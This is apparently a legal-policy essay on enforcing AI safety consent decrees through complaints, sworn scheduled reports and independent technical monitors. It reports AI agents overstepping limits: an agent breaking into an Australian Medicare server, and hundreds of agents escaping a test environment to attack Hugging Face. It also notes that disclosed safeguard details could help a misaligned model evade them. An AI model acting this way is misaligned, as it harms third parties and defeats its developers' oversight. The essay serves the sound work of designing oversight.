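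Two of the three terms in Larkmoor's decree, testing before internal deployment and protecting weights, fall into the last row. Only employees can see whether Larkmoor tests a model before its engineers start to use it. Weak protection of weights is even harder to notice. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company itself may never find out. A lax access rule can also last for years without causing a theft.

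These are also some of the terms that matter most. Amodei, for instance, worries about AI that helps build its successor, and that work happens inside a company before any release. A decree enforced on complaint would therefore work better for the duty to publish documents than for the duties meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### Checking the White House commitments from outside

The largest attempt to check AI developers' promises from outside shows how much outsiders cannot see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the time Apple joined in July 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each company using only what it had published itself up to the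 end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

A company scored one if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no such evidence. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. A company might protect its model weights very well but not disclose how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting.

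The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The differences between commitments are more relevant to complaints than the differences between companies. All sixteen companies published something about what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment was either 17% or 23%, because the paper's text and its detailed results give different scores for Palantir, a data analysis company: zero in one and full marks in the other. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

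High scores could be just as uninformative. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, mainly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. Some promises were too vague to judge. The commitments did not specify, for example, what would count as protecting children, so the researchers gave a point for any constructive step. Meta earned one for working with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

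Wang and colleagues had far more time and expertise than most people who might complain to a state attorney general, yet for nearly half of the company-indicator pairs they could not tell whether the company had kept its word. A decree plaintiff would have the advantage of terms more precise than the White House commitments, but outsiders can't always check whether a company is complying with a precise term. Larkmoor's duty to have two people approve each transfer of weights is clear, for example, but an outsider couldn't tell from Larkmoor's website whether the company was doing it.

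### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

In the early morning of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that someone at the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

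Services Australia, the agency that ran the website, did not notice the breach, and OpenAI did not notice it for weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company began this review because of the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It then took 29 more days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff there read the message a day and a half later. Until OpenAI sent that email, 83 days after the breach, only its own employees could have complained. Coker (2026) reported the breach in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on September 24, 97 days after it happened.

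The breach itself might not have violated a decree. A ban on internet access for test systems without the security officer's written approval would not have helped if the officer had approved access for research tasks, which often need it. A duty to report any access to systems outside an approved list within 72 hours would have worked better. If the 72 hours ran from August 12, the report was due on August 15, and OpenAI's email came 26 days later. OpenAI would clearly have broken this term, but the state would have had no way to know until September.

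Under the term drafted for Larkmoor, the clock starts when an employee or an automated alert first records the event, so a log that nobody reads doesn't start it. A stricter reading would start the clock in June, when the computers running the agent presumably logged what it did. The drafted term leaves a gap, because a developer that doesn't review its agents' logs would have less to report than one that does. The decree would therefore also need to require developers to review those logs within a fixed time.

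California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because its reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers then have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is also unclear whether the Medicare breach would count as a critical safety incident. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) gives a cyberattack that a model starts on its own as an example of something to report within 24 hours, but most of the statute's definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, and this breach hurt nobody.

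In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the victim alerted the developer. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in November 2026, describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking the platform for about two and a half days in July. By its account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. An organisation whose servers an agent misuses in this way may see only odd traffic and not know whose agent it is.

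Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers who could recognise the attack and a public reputation to protect, and it could have told a decree plaintiff within days. But a breach might have been hard to prove. If a decree banned employees from connecting test systems to the internet, OpenAI could reply that no employee had done so and that the agents had found their own way out. A term requiring OpenAI to monitor the test environment would fit the state's allegations better, but the evidence of a breach would be in OpenAI's records.

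Even though the attack was visible and the victim was known, the state needed about four months to get to court. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When he sued in November, he also accused OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Under an existing decree, the state could have gone straight to a contempt motion and relied on agreed inspection rights, which are harder for a company to obstruct.

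The Medicare breach came to light because somebody else's complaint prompted OpenAI to search its own records. This is a point in favour of relying on complaints, because one complaint can expose several unnoticed violations. But OpenAI decided when to begin the search, how far back to go and what to publish. Anthropic has also published accounts of incidents in which its agents attacked other organisations during tests. Both companies deserve credit for this, since most of these incidents might otherwise have stayed secret. However, a company's own list of incidents can't show how many it missed or left out, and a consent decree would give the company a new reason to keep the list short.

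### The arithmetic of deterrence

Enforcement on complaint fails if any one of several steps fails, and the chances multiply. Suppose that Larkmoor breaks a term of its decree, and that:

- the chance that an outsider learns of the breach is 0.3;
- the chance that someone who learns of it tells the state is 0.5;
- the chance that the state, once told, goes to court is 0.5;
- the chance that the judge then finds a violation is 0.7.

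These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. None is very low by itself, but their product is 0.0525, so the court would sanction about 5% of violations.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty times the chance of paying it. If Larkmoor gains $100 million from a breach, perhaps by releasing a model a month earlier than its tests would have allowed, and has a 5.25% chance of paying the penalty, the penalty must be at least $100 million divided by 0.0525, or about $1.9 billion, to deter the breach. At the same odds, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only a breach worth less than $52,500.

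The result depends heavily on who can see the breach. The table changes only the first probability and holds the other three constant.

| Kind of breach | Chance that an outsider learns of it | Share of violations sanctioned | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety report | 1.0 | 17.5% | $571 million |
| The original example | 0.3 | 5.3% | $1.9 billion |
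| Skipped test before internal deployment | 0.05 | 0.9% | $11.4 billion |

The first number is close to Dyck and colleagues' estimate for corporate fraud, so it is probably too high for violations that only insiders can see. The second may also be too high, judging by the survey of shop and restaurant workers. The third may be too low. According to GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Labor Department declined about 20% of wage complaints between 2014 and 2019 and took up the other 80%. But the department handles thousands of routine cases, whereas a contempt motion against an AI developer could occupy a small state office for a year. The fourth depends mostly on how well the parties drafted the decree.

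The model also leaves out reasons other than fines that companies obey court orders, including their reputation and most managers' unwillingness to defy a judge. It also ignores the growing risk to a developer that breaks its decree repeatedly. If ten breaches each carry an independent 5.25% chance of a sanction, the chance of at least one sanction is about 42%, and a state that proved one breach would then ask for the records of the others. But the breaches may not be independent. If Larkmoor's staff have learned to keep quiet about the first skipped test, they will probably keep quiet about the tenth.

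Wage law shows how far real penalties can fall below the level needed to deter violations. *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA* (Stansbury 2021) examines penalties under the federal minimum wage and overtime law. The Labor Department can add a civil penalty to the back wages an employer owes only if the violation was wilful or repeated, which was true of 11% of the violations it detected. Nearly half of those brought no civil penalty, and only 13% of wilful or repeat violators were charged a penalty larger than the back wages they owed. An employer has a financial reason to underpay workers if it expects to repay little more than it withheld, and only if caught.

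It makes more sense for a state to raise the odds that a violation is sanctioned than to make up for poor odds with a huge penalty. A judge could not impose a penalty of $1.9 billion in a civil contempt case where nobody was hurt and Larkmoor has since run the test it skipped, and Larkmoor would be unlikely to agree to such a sum in advance. If the chance that somebody outside Larkmoor learns of a breach rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of violations sanctioned would triple to about 16%, and a penalty of $635 million would be enough. That is still a lot of money, so the later steps have to improve as well.

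### Whistleblowers, rivals and watchdogs

Defenders of enforcement on complaint can fairly object that information leaks from AI developers unusually often. Their engineers move between competitors and talk to journalists, and many joined because they cared about safety. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees signed a public warning about their own industry. Such people can describe breaches that no outsider could see, as Peiter Zatko did at Twitter.

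California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against employees who report safety concerns or violations. Large developers must also tell staff about their rights, provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep whistleblowers informed. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These rules should make employees who know of a breach more likely to report it.

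However, the statute's special protections cover mainly staff who work on the risk of serious incidents, and an engineer who only uses an untested model to write code may not qualify. The anonymous channel leads to the company, not the state, and most of the retail and food service workers who complained also went to their managers. Some workers fear retaliation even where it is illegal. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) cites data showing that more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions because their employer might retaliate. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele to replace reliance on complaints with regular agency checks.

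A decree could go further than the statute by protecting anyone at Larkmoor who reports a suspected breach to the state, whatever their job, and by canceling any confidentiality agreement that would prevent the report. Engineers can't report a breach of a term they don't know about, so the decree could also require Larkmoor to give a copy to everyone who works on its models, as Live Nation had to do for venues. Rewards would probably help too. Dyck and colleagues found that they significantly raised the chance of someone exposing fraud, but SB 53 offers none. In larger cases, the SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. An AI researcher with valuable shares in her employer may need an offer on that scale.

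Support from colleagues also matters. In the survey by Weil and colleagues, union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government. The survey can't prove that unions caused the whole difference, but unions give workers legal advice and make it harder for employers to single them out. Most AI engineers have no union, though they can usually find another job more easily than a cook can.

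Suppose all this raised the chance that an outsider learns of a breach to 0.6 and the chance that the state hears of it to 0.8. If the last two chances stayed the same, the court would sanction about 17% of violations, three times as many as before. A breach worth $100 million to the developer would still be profitable unless the penalty came to nearly $600 million.

A developer's rivals have the expertise to notice a suspicious claim in its safety report, and they hire its former employees. But they also have reasons to stay silent. A developer that accuses another of skipping tests invites questions about its own testing, and a public accusation could disrupt the leading developers' current cooperation on safety. Groups such as the Midas Project have no models of their own to defend, so they are freer to complain.

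The Midas Project's first allegation under SB 53 shows how much a good watchdog can do. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and published a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk on its own scale. The company's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project compared the system card with the framework and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation five days after the release.

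OpenAI denied any violation. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the public benchmarks for working independently.

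The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by December 2026. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under unfair competition and nuisance law. The office may have quietly investigated GPT-5.3-Codex and cleared the company, or it may have decided that an attack with a victim made a stronger case.

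The first two chances in the arithmetic were close to one, because an outsider spotted the alleged breach within days and the state could read about it in *Fortune*. The case then stopped at the third step, where a watchdog can't make a prosecutor sue. It might well have failed at the fourth too. If the framework's sentence had been a term in a decree, OpenAI could have claimed the "fair ground of doubt" that defeats civil contempt, and a watchdog can't fix an unclear term.

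The Midas Project also depended on what OpenAI chose to publish. It could find the alleged breach because OpenAI disclosed the "high" rating and described the safeguards in the system card. OpenAI had no definitive test of whether the model could work independently for long periods, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project could dispute that judgement in public, but it could not question the experts or run the tests on OpenAI's internal systems.

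## Requiring reports on fixed dates

A decree can require Larkmoor to send the state the information that the Midas Project lacked, even if nobody has complained. Under scheduled reporting, the company files compliance reports on dates set in the decree.

When reports are due on fixed dates, the state can detect a violation even if the company says nothing. Larkmoor could skip a test and keep quiet without the state finding out, but if it misses a report due on April 30, the state will know on May 1, and the missed deadline is enough to prove the breach.

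The decree can also require an officer to swear to the facts. Before the head of research swears that Larkmoor ran every test in Annex A, she has to ask for the logs, and an honest company will find many of its own lapses this way. Lying in the report is a separate offence from skipping the test. Lying to a federal agency is a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. But the federal statute exempts what a party tells the judge in its own case, and it does not normally cover statements to a state attorney general. A state's decree should therefore require signatures under penalty of perjury.

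A misleading statement is not perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer had once had one, but replied only that his company had held an account in Zurich for six months. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because that answer was true. Likewise, an officer could be convicted for swearing that a named test finished on February 27 if it never ran, but not for swearing that Larkmoor "maintains a rigorous testing programme".

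Honest reports would make enforcement much more likely. In the earlier illustration, the court sanctioned about 5% of violations because outsiders seldom learned of a breach and did not always tell the state. If Larkmoor disclosed every breach itself, the state would learn of all of them, and the court would sanction 35%. A dishonest report would not raise the rate, and it may reassure officials who would otherwise have asked questions.

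### Choices in designing a report

The parties have at least six things to settle. The table gives a workable choice for Larkmoor on each.

| Choice | Term for Larkmoor | Case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Dates, test results, approvals and incidents for every covered model, with "none" written where there were none | A court can check a date more easily than an opinion that safeguards are adequate |
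| Frequency | Every quarter, and on the day that internal deployment of a new model begins | A model can go from first use to release between two quarterly reports |
| Signatory | The officer responsible for each duty, and the chief executive for the whole report | The officer knows the facts, and the chief executive controls the budget |
| Recipient | The decree plaintiff, with a one-page notice of filing to the court | The state can question the company, and the judge can see a missed date |
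| Publication | A public summary within 30 days; the full report stays confidential | Employees and outside researchers can spot a false claim |
| Retained records | Logs and raw results for five years | The state can test an old report against a later tip |

The content of the reports matters most, and existing laws offer little help with it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reports under the California, New York and EU rules. Under this format, developers report the means, motive and opportunity for two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For a misbehaving model, "means" includes its scores on tests of hacking or research skill, "motive" includes past incidents of cheating, and "opportunity" includes the systems it can reach.

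*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests more specific questions, such as what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether models typically run without human steering for minutes, hours or days. Answers like these suit a sworn report because the company can measure them. An assessment of a model's "motive" is closer to expert opinion, so the decree should require Larkmoor to supply the evidence behind it as well as its conclusion.

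Choosing who signs the reports involves a trade-off between knowledge and power. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and finance chief of each public company to certify its accounts, with prison terms for knowingly certifying false ones. In the first major case, over fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth, a former finance chief pleaded guilty to certifying false accounts, but a jury acquitted the chief executive, who denied knowing of the fraud. The same defence could succeed at Larkmoor if only the chief executive signed. The head of research could not easily claim to be unaware that her own department had skipped a test.

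The judge could also receive the full reports, as in the Microsoft antitrust case, where the parties filed regular status reports. But a judge is unlikely to read hundreds of pages of test results, and a company's lawyers write more cautiously when the public may see the court file.

Publishing the reports carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a developer's safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, evade them, and that figures on computing power could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. They would limit public versions to summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because it could guide a malicious employee. The public summary is still worth having because it makes complaints more specific. For example, an engineer who reads that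 her team ran every test, and knows that it did not, can report that false claim.

Larkmoor would want the power to redact the summary, and it could abuse that power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators could work inside developers, has a sensible rule that redactions should protect sensitive information and not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable. The state would hold the full report, so it could check whether Larkmoor had followed the rule.

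### How long a violation waits

Even an honest report is late. Suppose that a violation is equally likely to happen at any moment in a reporting period of length T. On average it happens halfway through, so it waits T/2 for the period to end, and then for the time the company has to prepare its report, f:

Average delay = T/2 + f

The longest delay, for a violation on the first day, is T + f. The table allows the company 30 days to file.

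| Reporting period | Average wait until the period ends | Average delay with filing | Longest delay with filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Three months | 46 days | 76 days | 121 days |
| One year | 183 days | 213 days | 395 days |
| Two years | 365 days | 395 days | 760 days |

Monthly reports would triple the paperwork of quarterly ones but shorten the average delay between a violation and its report by only a month, because the filing time would stay the same. With biennial reports, which the FTC has often used for privacy, an average of a year passes after a violation before anyone starts writing the report. A company that plans a violation can make the delay longer than average by acting just after a reporting period begins.

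These delays are long by the standards of AI development. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. The average wait under quarterly reporting is about as long, not counting the time allowed for filing. If a developer on the same timetable skipped a test on the first day, its report for the first quarter would arrive on April 30, more than three weeks after the announcement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal means of halting AI systems, reports that Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. At that pace, a two-year cycle could cover several generations of models.

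The period of internal use before release has also been getting shorter. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023, long enough for a quarterly report to reach the state in time. Delaney and colleagues note that outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before release, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer itself.

The remedy is to tie some reports to events as well as dates. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report certain test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under the term in the table above, Larkmoor would have to report its March 1 deployment that day and state when it had run the tests. The quarterly report is then a check on the same-day reports,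 since an officer must swear that Larkmoor has left nothing out.

A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI took weeks to notice its agent's June break-in at the Medicare website, so a report for the second quarter, due on July 30, would probably have left it out. The breach would then have appeared in the next report, on October 30, seven weeks after OpenAI's late email to the Australian government. A decree therefore also needs the 72-hour duty to report incidents.

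### What Facebook's assessors missed

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook shows that a report can be on time and still useless. The order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The first assessment found that the programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Facebook released a redacted version of the assessment.

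In 2014 an academic's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had not taken the quiz but had a friend who had. The academic passed much of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. The accounting firm PwC nevertheless gave Facebook's controls a favourable assessment for the two years to February 2017. It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. The public and the FTC learned the scale of the problem from the press in March 2018.

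A month later, Gray (2018), a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explained the failure in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, based on the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments. Both companies had chosen a type of review called an attestation, in which management makes assertions about its own programme and the assessor looks for evidence that they hold. Google made seven assertions, including that it had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a privacy policy, training for some staff and a form for managers to fill in when a problem arose.

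Gray pointed out that this reasoning can be circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies the programme based on that assertion. She cited a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high-jump contest in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert said that, for example, an assessor checks that the company has a policy against weak passwords, whereas an auditor tries to create an account with one.

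Gray's most important point for AI is that a review based on management's assertions will rarely find problems that a company has overlooked or inadequately disclosed, which is how the FTC's privacy cases usually arose. If nobody at Facebook listed data sharing by other people's apps as a risk, the assessor had no assertion about it to test, and quarterly assessments of the same kind would have missed it too. Gray worked from heavily redacted documents and could not be sure which auditing standards the assessors had followed, so they may have done more than she could see. But according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede that companies could set their own terms for these reviews.

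The settlement that Facebook reached in 2019, and that a judge approved in April 2020, dealt with much of this. Besides the $5 billion penalty, it required:

- Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers to certify every quarter that the privacy programme met the order's requirements, with possible criminal penalties for a false certificate;
- an assessor to gather its own evidence through sampling and testing, and not to rely mainly on management's assertions;
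- a privacy committee of independent directors, which would meet the assessor every quarter;
- a report to the FTC within 30 days of confirming that somebody had compromised the data of 500 or more users.

Gray had also wanted boards to take responsibility for the assessments. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, but Meta disputed this. The agency cited several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in the privacy programme. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that changing how the assessor worked did more to reveal problems than requiring executives to certify compliance, since they had been certifying it throughout.

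### Boeing's reports to prosecutors

Boeing reported to the government for three years with no independent monitor to check its reports. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, improved its programme for preventing fraud, met prosecutors at least quarterly and sent them yearly reports. The department decided against a monitor, partly because it thought the misconduct had not been pervasive or involved senior managers.

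On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The agreement gave the department another six months to decide whether Boeing had complied. In May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing said it had honoured the agreement.

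This breach concerned fraud, not workmanship, so the missing bolts did not by themselves prove it. But the department had announced no breach during three years of meetings and reports, and it found one within five months of an accident reported around the world. The reports probably gave prosecutors a fair account of the policies Boeing had adopted, but the company's compliance office may not have known whether factory workers followed them.

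The plea deal that followed would have added an independent monitor, but a judge rejected it, and in 2025 the department accepted a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire. An AI developer's reports should cover events as well as programmes. Otherwise, Larkmoor could truthfully describe an excellent testing policy in every report while its engineers used untested models.

### Sworn statements that a model is gone

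When an order requires a company to delete a model, a sworn report may be the only evidence that it did. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had trained a face-recognition model on customers' pictures without proper consent. The FTC's 2021 administrative consent order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from the biometric data it had collected from users, and required it to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. A 2024 court order gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days to delete its face-recognition images and everything derived from them, and also required a sworn statement. The order banned the chain from using such systems in its shops for five years.

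Perez argues that this kind of remedy is most useful for AI, because the danger lies in the weights and their derivatives rather than in anything a person does. A state might want deletion if Larkmoor trained a dangerous model in breach of the decree. But outsiders cannot readily confirm the deletion. Anyone with access can copy the weights quickly, and further training can make a descendant of the model hard to recognise. Both orders therefore depend on the company's word. Perez thinks an agency could learn to verify such claims through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise to do so.

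Deletion is hard to verify, partly because a log can show that somebody ran a deletion command on a particular server but can't rule out other copies. Facebook had the same problem when it asked the people behind the Cambridge Analytica affair to certify that they had deleted its users' data. They certified that they had, but journalists later reported that copies remained.

Removing particular data from a model, which researchers call unlearning, is easier to test, but the test depends on access to the model. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) distinguishes between a released model showing no traces of a record and having selectively forgotten it. General damage to the model can erase the traces without selective forgetting. Some checks need the versions from both before and after the removal, which the owner or a regulator may have but an ordinary customer does not. A decree could require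 Larkmoor to keep the earlier version under seal until someone has checked the result. That would not work for a model so dangerous that the state wanted every copy destroyed.

### The summaries California already receives

California already requires scheduled reports on AI models that the public has not seen. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Developers submit them through a secure portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Delaney and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text.

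The statute specifies little about what a summary must contain. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or a model that evades its developer's control. But Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that it leaves "internal use" undefined. A developer could argue that agents in a test environment are not in use, and so leave out the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. The duty also covers only "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that made few assessments would have little to summarise, though it would risk breaking its own framework.

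Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying risk assessments public and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee listed a duty for the agency to review reports of critical safety incidents but no such duty for the summaries. The agency's annual report to legislators, which begins in 2027, will likewise cover incidents. The attorney general, the only official who can sue under the statute, does not receive the summaries automatically.

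Supporters and critics disagree about how much the summaries are worth. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes them as part of a continuous feedback loop between developers and regulators, rather than a one-time act of compliance. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality unless the agency analyses them and shares what it learns, since companies must file even when nothing has changed. The critics have the stronger argument for now, because a feedback loop depends on responses and the statute does not require anyone to respond.

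By December 2026, a developer on the quarterly schedule would have filed about three summaries, but no enforcement action based on one appears to have become public. An official may have read a summary and called the company with concerns, and the confidentiality rules would keep that call secret, but the public evidence is not encouraging. The victim raised the alarm over the Hugging Face attack, and the state later took the view that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

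State officials have since recommended going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced proposals for baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development and deployment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about a fast-moving technology, but also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

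A decree could improve on the summaries without new legislation. It could require Larkmoor to send the attorney general the full assessment on a date that Larkmoor cannot move, and require the state to respond with questions or an acknowledgement within 30 days. The duty to respond matters because the attorney general's office would have to read the assessment before replying. A small office might still struggle to understand it, and would need money for technical advisers.

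### Which of Larkmoor's promises reports can police

Scheduled reports are almost enough on their own to enforce the first of Larkmoor's three promises, to publish a safety report before each release. The company lists its releases every quarter, the state compares the list with Larkmoor's website, and customers would soon notice if a release were missing from the list. Larkmoor could still publish false results, but it would also have to falsify the raw data and keep the falsified records for five years, while the employees who ran the tests moved on to other companies.

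Reports give the state about half of what it needs to enforce the promise to test models before internal deployment. An officer has to look for the test log before signing, so she will notice if somebody forgot the test. Reports will also deter an officer who is unwilling to risk prison for a faster launch. But if a team uses a new model without telling the head of research, she can sign a false report in good faith, which is not perjury. The digital fingerprint in the report identifies the model Larkmoor tested, but the state cannot compare it with the model engineers are using unless somebody can look at Larkmoor's computers.

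The promise to protect model weights is the least suited to reports. Larkmoor can list every transfer in its logs and the two people who approved each one, which would expose careless record-keeping. But a competent thief, or an employee who knows how to avoid the logs, would leave no transfer to list, and the security chief could truthfully swear each quarter that she knew of no unapproved copy.

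## Appointing an independent monitor or technical committee

A monitor can compare Larkmoor's records with what is running on its computers, which an officer who signs a report often cannot do. For example, it can open the engineers' coding tool, read the digital fingerprint of the model behind it, and check whether that model appears in the test log. It can start looking without a complaint or an admission. How much it finds depends on who chose it, what it is allowed to see, and whom it reports to.

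### Masters, monitors and committees

A special master works for the judge. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court appoint one to perform duties the parties have agreed to, or to handle matters after trial that the court's own judges could not deal with effectively and in time. The appointment order must state the master's duties and pay, and when the master may talk to one side alone. A master can hold hearings and recommend contempt sanctions, but if a party objects to a finding of fact, the judge normally decides it afresh.

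It helps if the parties agree to the master's role in advance. In December 1997, a judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a dispute over whether Microsoft had broken its 1995 decree by tying its web browser to Windows. Microsoft objected, and in 1998 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. cancelled the appointment, ruling that interpreting the decree was the judge's job.

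Corporate monitors usually come from settlements with prosecutors. HSBC, a bank, accepted one in 2012 after admitting that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through it. The monitor is typically a former prosecutor who has a team of lawyers and accountants and reports to the government. The judge may have little involvement. When an HSBC customer asked a court to publish the monitor's report, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to see it because it was not a judicial document.

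A technical committee is a better model for AI because its members are engineers who can examine the product itself. The best-documented example is the committee that spent more than eight years inside Microsoft.

### How Microsoft's committee worked

In 2001 an appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in personal computer operating systems by obstructing rival software. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine states. Other states held out for tougher terms and asked for a special master, but the judge refused to appoint one, eWeek reported. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the settlement as its *Final Judgment* (2002), which was due to last five years.

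The judgment created a committee of three experts in software design. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before their appointment, and could not do so for two years after their service ended. Microsoft paid all the committee's expenses, including its staff, and provided a permanent office on its campus. Members could interview employees, copy documents, use any system that employees could use, and study Microsoft's source code. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a violation.

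In return, Microsoft got strict secrecy. Committee members could not make public statements or testify, and their findings could not be used as evidence in an enforcement hearing. The plaintiffs could still use a tip from the committee to find their own evidence. The secrecy probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but it meant the government would have had to prove any violation a second time.

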